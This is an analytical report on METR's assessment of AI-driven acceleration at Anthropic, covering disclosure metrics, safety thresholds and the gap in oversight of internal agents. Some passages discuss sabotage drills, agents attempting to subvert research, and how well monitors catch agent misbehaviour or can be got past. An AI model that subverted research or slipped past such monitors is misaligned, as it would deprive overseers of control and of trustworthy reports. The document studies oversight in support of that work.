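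According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic's records did include the date each model became available to most employees. Those dates put released and unreleased models on one timeline, and they also mark when each model can begin to help with research.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR also relied on interviews and internal measurements, many of which Anthropic redacted.

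The published evidence that the pace of progress has doubled comes mainly from AECI. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The index makes a doubling plausible, but METR's confidence in it must rest partly on evidence that outsiders can't see.

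Anthropic had published a ratio of about 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and newer, unreleased internal models account for most of the rise to 1.9. These later models keep improving faster than the old trend, which makes it difficult to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

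dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. This was an informal forum exercise with few data points, but it shows that a reader can accept every score in the chart and still conclude that the lasting acceleration is well below a doubling.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

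METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Much of the progress in Anthropic's models still comes from larger training runs, but if compute kept growing at the same rate, it would add about as many points a year as before, and the extra 14 points would need another cause. One model could still have been larger than the trend even if compute grew steadily over the whole period, which is one reason it remains unclear whether there was a jump at Mythos.

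METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first increased, but it could not publish the details. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mention hiring, which one of them calls the biggest factor, and a third favours a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. If Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would also look like an acceleration.

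METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. One researcher described how this could happen: people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they try far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The speedup METR describes comes mainly from AI helping people. The 80% figure is an informed judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI.

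The AI Futures Project converts METR's central figures into a progress speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. That is the result if the causes multiply, since 1.74 from AI times 1.15 from everything else makes 2. Applying the same method to METR's wider range gives very different answers:

| Overall pace compared with before | Speedup from AI if it caused half | Speedup from AI if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
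| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The lower figures would fit many of the more cautious estimates of researcher uplift from earlier in 2026. The highest would mean that AI alone had more than doubled the pace of progress.

### Catching up with other companies

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have trailed its competitors in 2025, in which case some of its later progress was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the old frontier look better than it was and the later acceleration look smaller than it was.

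Public scores give some support to the first explanation. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores for the best public models at the start and end of each period. In both rows, the period starts with Claude 3 Opus and ends with Claude Fable 5.

| Points gained per year | March 2024 to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| All companies | 14.8 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

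In the second period, Anthropic's best score rose by nearly 16 points, about 3 of which closed its gap with GPT-5. These slopes are rough, because each depends on two scores that could be wrong by several points. But they show that Anthropic's models can start improving much faster without the frontier speeding up as much.

Epoch's overall frontier trend shows no second break. In data running to the summer of 2026, the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. More recently, Globaia gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5's score 15 months earlier, a rise of about 19 points a year. The 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took about 14 months, or nearly 18 points a year. The pace barely changed between these two periods, although roughly half of the recent 24 points came after June. That could be the start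 of a steeper trend or the effect of one exceptional model.

The most serious challenge to METR's attribution also comes from comparing companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress has therefore roughly doubled once. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's may also be an effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

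This explanation is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. It also weakens the objection that a change of method should give only a temporary boost, whereas Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year. OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024.

If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, since its researchers also rely heavily on agents. In Epoch AI's scores, the best result from OpenAI's public models rose 13.4 points in the 11 months between o1-mini and GPT-5, and 11.7 points in the next 11 months, to July 2026. This lack of acceleration favours nostalgebraist's account. But OpenAI's use of agents grew most during that summer, and better research takes months to reach a finished model. The scores of its models from late 2026 and early 2027 will be a fairer test.

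### Compute efficiency as a signal

A capability index combines the effects of larger training runs and better methods. Compute efficiency isolates the effect of better methods by measuring how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same score. If a score that took 900 chip-days last year takes 300 now, efficiency has tripled. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues used estimates that efficiency has recently grown 2.5- to 3-fold a year.

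METR's result would imply a large change in that rate. Cunningham and colleagues equate 6.5 index points with a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. If that conversion also holds for AECI, and for compute as well as efficiency, then 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold annual increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency rose by a factor of 3, training compute rose by a factor of about 3.3.

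A gain of 29 points a year would require effective compute to grow 84-fold annually. With compute still growing 3.3-fold, efficiency would need to improve about 25-fold a year, doubling every two and a half months instead of every seven and a half. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) similarly estimates that efficiency would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

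Anthropic could check this without relying on a trend line by using its current methods to train a model that just matches its best model of October 2025. If efficiency improved 25-fold in the year since then, this would take about 4% of the original compute. If it took a third, the old trend in efficiency would have continued, and the extra points must have come from another source. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.

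Comparisons between public models are much less reliable. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 in March 2025, slightly more than Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had scored eight months earlier. 27B and 405B are the models' sizes in billions of adjustable numbers. If both trained on similar amounts of text, Gemma needed about a fifteenth of the compute. That would be a far faster gain in efficiency than tripling every year, but this pair was chosen for its contrast and is not typical. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to produce them.

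Reasoning models add another difficulty because they can score higher by using more compute on each answer. A fair comparison of training compute has to hold fixed both the score and the compute used to answer. Otherwise, a company could appear to need less compute for training when it has only shifted that compute to answering users.

### How forecasters read the assessment

In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI assistance was probably not yet causing a large acceleration. On Anthropic's index, Mythos had delivered about six months of progress in two months, but Todd thought this was more likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. An uplift of 1.6 times, which Todd found more credible than the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff, would make overall progress only about 1.2 times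 as fast.

Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two large releases were also above trend. The models METR examined were above trend, at least on Anthropic's index, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't rule out catching up. Todd also suggested following the price of renting chips, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling about 30% annually. Rising prices could mean that AI workers are becoming more valuable, but they could also result from ordinary growth in demand.

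The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In August, even its most bullish forecaster had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by now. The group's November update puts the current pace about five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario. According to Globaia, all six authors now expect an AI in 2027 that can do all of a leading company's coding and match its best people's research judgement. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and was surprised mainly by other people's surprise. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

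These forecasts assume that the pace of progress more than doubles. If progress continues at twice its old rate, 2027 will bring about two years' worth. In the AI Futures Project's model, each gain also speeds up the next, so the year brings four to five years' worth. METR's data are consistent with both scenarios. The newsletter Scheme, which Globaia cites, argues that if one larger training run caused a jump and the lasting speedup is a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 instead of 2027.

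Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, gives a reason to expect feedback. If efficiency is improving 2 to 3 times as fast and labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast, because each doubling of research speed takes a fourfold increase in labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a constant uplift would not keep progress at the higher rate. Cotra therefore puts the uplift needed today at about 10. If that is right, AI's contribution must already be growing to sustain that rate.

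This argument assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and it is sensitive to the size of the effect. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 1.7x speedup in progress from AI requires a researcher uplift of a little under 4x, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of about 12 in October, close to the estimate of 10. But the staff answered informal Slack polls by choosing an emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Given METR's earlier experience with self-reports, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

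Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two camps. He finds strong evidence that more capable models now add a great deal of research labour and that full automation is closer than he had thought, but he learned less about whether compute will eventually limit the feedback. Anthropic's progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps but does not test the more moderate view that scarce compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that the evidence points towards accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

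Naam questions what the index measures, and estimates that the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's agents on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than a conversion from Epoch's index implied. METR's finding applies only to well-specified tasks, so it can be correct even if agents improve slowly at the messier work of running a research programme. Slow progress on that work would be a problem for the 2027 forecasts, which require AI to take it over.

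### Data that would separate the causes

The training test described above would separate better methods from more compute, but it would not show whether agents or people produced the methods. To find out, Anthropic could list the main changes in each new model and retrain small models with one change removed at a time, to estimate how many index points each change contributed. Researchers could then use project records to judge how much later each change would have been ready without agents. Agents would get much more credit for a gain that came from hundreds of experiments nobody had time to run by hand than for a training method that people had already designed in 2024.

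Hiring at a steady percentage rate is also part of the old trend, so only an increase in that rate, or in the quality of the people hired, can help explain a steeper slope. New staff and new models arrived at different times, so knowing when each arrived would help separate their effects.

An outside group could test the influence of benchmark choice by fixing a set of secret tasks in advance and running old and new models from every company on them. Some of the tasks should need expert judges, since automatic scoring favours the skills that reinforcement learning improves most easily. If the progress of Anthropic's models accelerated as much on these tasks as on AECI, tuning to familiar benchmarks would be an unlikely explanation. If it accelerated only on the automatically scored tasks, the acceleration would be real but limited to a narrow range of skills.

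Even without new access, a one-time change should become distinguishable from a feedback loop. At its present pace, Anthropic's index would rise by about 29 points in 2027. If a feedback loop compressed four to five years of progress at the old rate into that year, the index would rise by 60 to 75 points. That gap would exceed the error in any model's score well before the end of the year, provided the benchmarks are still hard enough to measure it.

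## What companies disclose and who can check it

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast relies partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish. Most other figures on AI-driven research come from the companies, which decide what to count and when to release it. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that would provide more complete information. Readers can also use the list to check what the public can find out so far.

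### The fourteen metrics

Five of the metrics come from experiments. Companies would report how well models do on AI research tasks, how people, AI and teams of both compare on those tasks, how often models misbehave in tests, and how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given score. They would also run drills in which they tell a model to sabotage research and see whether their monitoring catches it. Two more metrics come from surveys: how much staff think AI helps them, and how much AI influenced high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run.

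Three operational metrics, drawn from records of daily work, cover how researchers spend their time, how often AI-produced work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The four organisational metrics are the number and performance of researchers, the distribution of compute, the capital share of research spending, and lists of actions that AI may take without approval.

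To measure defects, a company would take random samples of AI-produced code, data analyses and training logs. For each item, it would record who reviewed it, what was wrong, how serious the problem was and when someone noticed. Readers need to know the volume of work as well as the defect rate. If the share of changes with a serious bug stays at 1% while a company merges eight times as many changes, it has eight times as many serious bugs. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but experts may disagree about whether an analysis is flawed, and they may not discover the flaw until long afterwards.

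The distribution of compute is the share that goes to each activity, including pre-training, experiments, serving customers and running the company's own agents. A rising share for internal agents suggests that AI is doing more of the research. Comparing the compute used by internal agents with the compute that serves customers helps rule out ordinary company growth, which would increase both.

The capital share is a simple ratio:

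capital share = spending on compute for research ÷ total research spending

Suppose a company spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else. Its capital share is 75%. If it spends another $500 million on running agents, the share rises to 78%. But spending that $500 million on a larger training run would raise the share just as much, so the capital share is weak evidence of automation unless the company also publishes how it uses its compute.

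A permission list might allow agents to edit experiment code freely but require a person's approval to change the main training program or start a run on more than 1,000 chips. If the company later raised that limit to 10,000 chips, outsiders would learn that it was trusting its agents with more. But practice may differ from policy, because someone who approves hundreds of requests a day is probably not examining them closely.

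The table compares the 14 metrics with what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. A dash marks a metric without a known public figure.

| Metric | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Experimental** | | |
| Scores on AI research tasks | With model releases | With model releases |
| People, AI and mixed teams compared | Occasional studies | – |
| Sabotage drills | – | – |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | With model releases | With model releases |
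| Compute efficiency | Shared with METR, then redacted | – |
| **Survey** | | |
| Staff views on productivity | 2025 survey, 2026 polls | November 2026 survey |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | – | – |
| **Operational** | | |
| Researchers' time | – | November 2026 |
| Defects in AI-produced work | – | – |
| Attempts to subvert research | Partial: rate of blocked actions, August 2026 | Partial: reports on single incidents |
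| **Organisational** | | |
| Number and performance of researchers | Headcount shared with METR | – |
| Distribution of compute | One week in July 2026 | Partial: reinforcement learning, August 2026 |
| Capital share | – | Partial: agent use compared with labour costs |
| Lists of permitted actions | – | – |

Technical difficulty doesn't explain all of the gaps. Chan and colleagues consider the capital share highly feasible to report because companies already record these costs for budgets and taxes. They rate permission lists nearly as feasible, since any company that uses agents has to decide what to let them do. But disclosing either would reveal something about a company's strategy or security. Sabotage drills take more work because a company has to build a realistic copy of its research environment, and defect records do because it has to track which parts of a document a model wrote.

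Other developers also publish some relevant figures. Google told investors that AI generates half of its new code, and it has released data on how its agents perform on internal work. Meta describes training failures and kernel speedups in engineering papers. xAI has published a safety framework. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its DeepSeek-V3 technical report (2024) that training the model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. That total excludes earlier research and experiments, which one would need to include to measure research automation. The companies' figures measure different things, so they can't be compared with each other or with Anthropic's automation index.

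Even complete figures could arrive too late because, as Chan and colleagues point out, many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. If one task that only people can currently do is holding up the research, automating it could also speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

### The oversight gap

Several of the metrics are meant to track what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the work and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Capacity for oversight matters too, but a company with enough reviewers can still choose to skip reviews to save time.

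Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 changes a week that deserve careful review. Staff could review 800 but review only 700, which leaves 300 unreviewed. A year later, agents produce 3,000 such changes a week, and better tools let the same staff review 2,000. If they review only 1,800, they leave 1,200 unreviewed, even though their capacity to review has more than doubled.

Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents can also take over routine work and free people to check results. But they produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Faster progress also makes mistakes more serious, because each decision to train a new model could lead to a larger jump in capability.

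Anthropic's September figures describe only part of its oversight. According to Park, an automated monitor checked every agent action in August 2026, and the company blocked 0.002% of them. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform took one action a minute around the clock, about 6,000 actions would be blocked each week. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. If every blocked action was harmful, the same published figure would mean that about one action in 45,000 is harmful if the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, or one in 5,000 if it catches only 10%. Park therefore suggests that Anthropic publish how often its monitor detects known misbehaviour and let outsiders try to get past it, much like the sabotage drills on Chan and colleagues' list. Full coverage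 means only that a monitor processed every action, and doesn't show that it detected the harmful ones.

### Research compute spent on safety

Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. One week is a small sample. If a large training run had begun that week and increased total research compute by half, the share would have fallen from 6% to 4% without any cut in safety work.

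Sources disagree about what a companion figure of 12% measures. Park gives it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research, which would mean that AI-led research devotes more of its compute to safety than other research does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as AI-led research's share of all research compute. In that case, AI led roughly a quarter of the work with 12% of the compute, perhaps because people still directed the largest experiments. Readers need exact definitions of safety work and AI-led research to interpret either percentage. Park also recommends that an outsider rerun Anthropic's classification on a random sample.

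*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more demanding scheme. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had labelled as not improving capabilities, so that readers could judge whether the labels were fair. The company would choose these projects at random, each with a probability proportional to the compute it used.

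Dean and Larsen expect companies to look for loopholes if the figures determine how fast they may develop AI. A company could rent chips elsewhere, or count research that makes models both safer and more capable as safety work. They argue that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. Auditors could then tell whether capabilities research takes two-thirds of a company's compute or a fifth, but not whether a safety share of 6% had doubled.

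### What METR could see and publish

METR's first reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research started from the company's own arguments. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence Anthropic relied on, including internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

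METR's assessment between August and October went much further, because METR could ask for evidence and build its own case. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but according to Brinsa, METR still got more access than it expected. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

While this work was under way, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six are working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief,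 said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second evaluator could at least show whether METR's conclusions depend on how it weighs the evidence.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because a competitor that knew why Anthropic's models improved faster could work out which methods to copy, and the spread of those methods would speed up the process that METR was assessing. But a company could use the same right to hide embarrassing information, and readers can't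 tell how much of the missing material is dangerous to share.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say by how much.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that this table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers should therefore know where hidden evidence affected the result. They can examine the published benchmark analysis themselves, but they can't check how METR weighed the rest of the evidence, so they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal",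 as METR put it. Even full publication would have left some uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

The news coverage left out some of this uncertainty. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presents the doubling as fact, without METR's wide range.

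### What the law requires

The California law, New York law and European code that govern frontier AI do not require companies to publish how much of their research AI does or how much faster AI makes it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest. It has applied since January 2026 and places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of compute. As Chan and colleagues note, these companies must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

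These companies must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. A company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It can comply without reporting how much of its work is automated, how much more productive AI makes its researchers, or how many chips its agents use. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to be accurate in what they choose to disclose.

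Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. After later amendments, it largely follows the Californian model, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter assess their most capable models for severe risks, including by considering whether the models can automate AI research, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. These reports are mostly confidential, and companies publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act also requires companies to document training compute,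 which matters more now that many have stopped publishing it. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

Voluntary promises fill some of these gaps but are difficult to enforce. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's safety policy called for it to publish a discussion of some internally deployed models within 30 days. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company missed this deadline and that an earlier release to a few outside customers may have required immediate publication. No regulator was responsible for deciding whether that reading of the policy is right.

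OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking of AI-driven research. A company that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none in return, and a requirement on every company would remove that reason to stay silent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Even a law that only required publication would have to define the metrics precisely, or each company would choose the definitions that suited it.

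Chan and colleagues suggest that governments receive the most sensitive figures in confidence. They propose this for AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts to subvert research, the distribution of compute and the capital share. Governments could then publish industry-wide averages. This would protect trade secrets, unless the average covered only two companies, in which case each could work out the other's figure from its own. An average could also hide the company that matters most. If AI leads half of the research at one company and 5% at four others, the average is only 14%. Because the published average would be a poor warning, governments would need people who can interpret the individual reports.

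### Reasons to overstate or understate

Fast research attracts investors and recruits, so companies have a reason to make their AI look as useful as possible. Anthropic published its figures on AI-written code and its training-code test days after it filed to go public, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that they were all self-reported and unaudited. Anthropic had something to gain, but the timing doesn't show that it exaggerated, and it warned that its code output multiple almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Its later multiple of 45 came from a securities filing, where legal liability for false statements makes an invented number less likely but doesn't prevent a company from choosing a flattering definition.

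Sakana AI's kernel announcement is a clearer case of overstatement, though apparently an honest mistake. Outsiders could catch it because they could run the code, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can check its usage records.

Companies also have reasons to understate AI's contribution. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might fear government intervention. Individual researchers may also be reluctant to admit how much AI contributed to an important decision. A company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals may want them to underestimate its agents.

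The best-documented case of a possible understatement is in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

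The public wording was not false, and nothing shows that Anthropic chose it to mislead. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in its estimate in the public version, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. But a reader would reasonably take "not yet" to mean the threshold was some way off. The difference mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. METR still agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

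In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, provided it isn't silently omitting the worst of it. Punishing a company for candour would encourage others to publish less, so it would be a mistake to compare companies by how worrying their reports look. The most worrying report may also come from the company that looked hardest for problems.

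Knowing a company's interests isn't enough to tell which way its figures are biased. Anthropic benefits from looking productive to investors, but its chief executive also argues that AI development is accelerating and needs to slow down. Evidence of rapid acceleration supports that argument and could prompt regulators to act on it. An auditor can check for bias more directly by comparing the private estimate with the public wording, as METR did in the August case, and by recalculating old figures whenever a definition changes.

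## Thresholds meant to trigger action

An early warning threshold is useful only if crossing it changes what a company does. A tripwire is a threshold that a company sets in advance, along with the action it will take if it crosses it. To be usable, a tripwire needs a measurable quantity, a baseline, someone who decides whether the company has crossed it, and enough lead time to act.

OpenAI already has such a rule on a small scale, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, detectors check their internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm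 is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so a disagreement can't delay the pause indefinitely. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

Confirming that a company's progress has doubled takes much longer than 30 minutes. Suppose a better method takes three months to reach a finished model, and the company then waits for two more models, two months apart, to rule out a fluke. It learns of the doubling seven months after research sped up, and by then it has done as much research as would have taken 14 months at the old pace.

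### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The current version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet the policy's threshold for AI-driven research. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would normally take two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

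OpenAI's thresholds below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all research staff, or progress doubles with automation as a substantial cause | Closer monitoring, security research, alignment assessments and risk reports |
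| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
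| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and the same review |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has crossed one of these thresholds or using it internally on a large scale.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the only one in the table that requires a halt, but its speed test would trigger very late. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would make as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace before meeting it. Under Greenblatt's assumptions about labour and compute, that fivefold pace also requires a researcher uplift of about 34. A superhuman research agent might appear sooner, but the definition doesn't say how to recognise one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it would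 revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release.

Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same trend qualifies. Each of the three companies decides for itself whether its threshold has been met. An outside evaluator such as METR can disagree publicly but can't trigger the action.

Anthropic plans to respond to its threshold mainly with supervision. It aims to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also wants its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. These measures could make fast research safer, but they don't limit its speed.

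Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. In 2025, Anthropic was committed to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The current policy separates what the company plans to do alone from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but the current policy also allows Anthropic to cross its own threshold without having to slow down.

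### Anthropic's doubling test in 2026

In its April system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In the passage Kwa quotes, the company added that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) introduced the revised threshold. The company still put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but by then its private central estimate was only just below. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speedup of 2025, but believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining it. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

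In a filing on 26 October for its sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. In another on 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published its estimate of a doubling, from which Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

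On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the 9 November one is about a single model and the 10 November one is about the company's expected research progress, but they show how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. The forecasting site FutureSearch treats the filing as a strong precursor to a formal determination, but its question requires a statement that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

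The test counts expected progress, which gives it some of the lead time that benchmark trends lack. By the time benchmark scores show a steeper trend, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check the test's result. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow.

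### How definitions change the verdict

METR's central figures are an overall pace of 2 times the baseline, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. There are two reasonable ways to calculate AI's part:

simple shares: 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

logarithmic shares: 2^0.8 = 1.74

The first method divides the extra progress among its causes, while the second assumes that their effects multiply together. Under the first method, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

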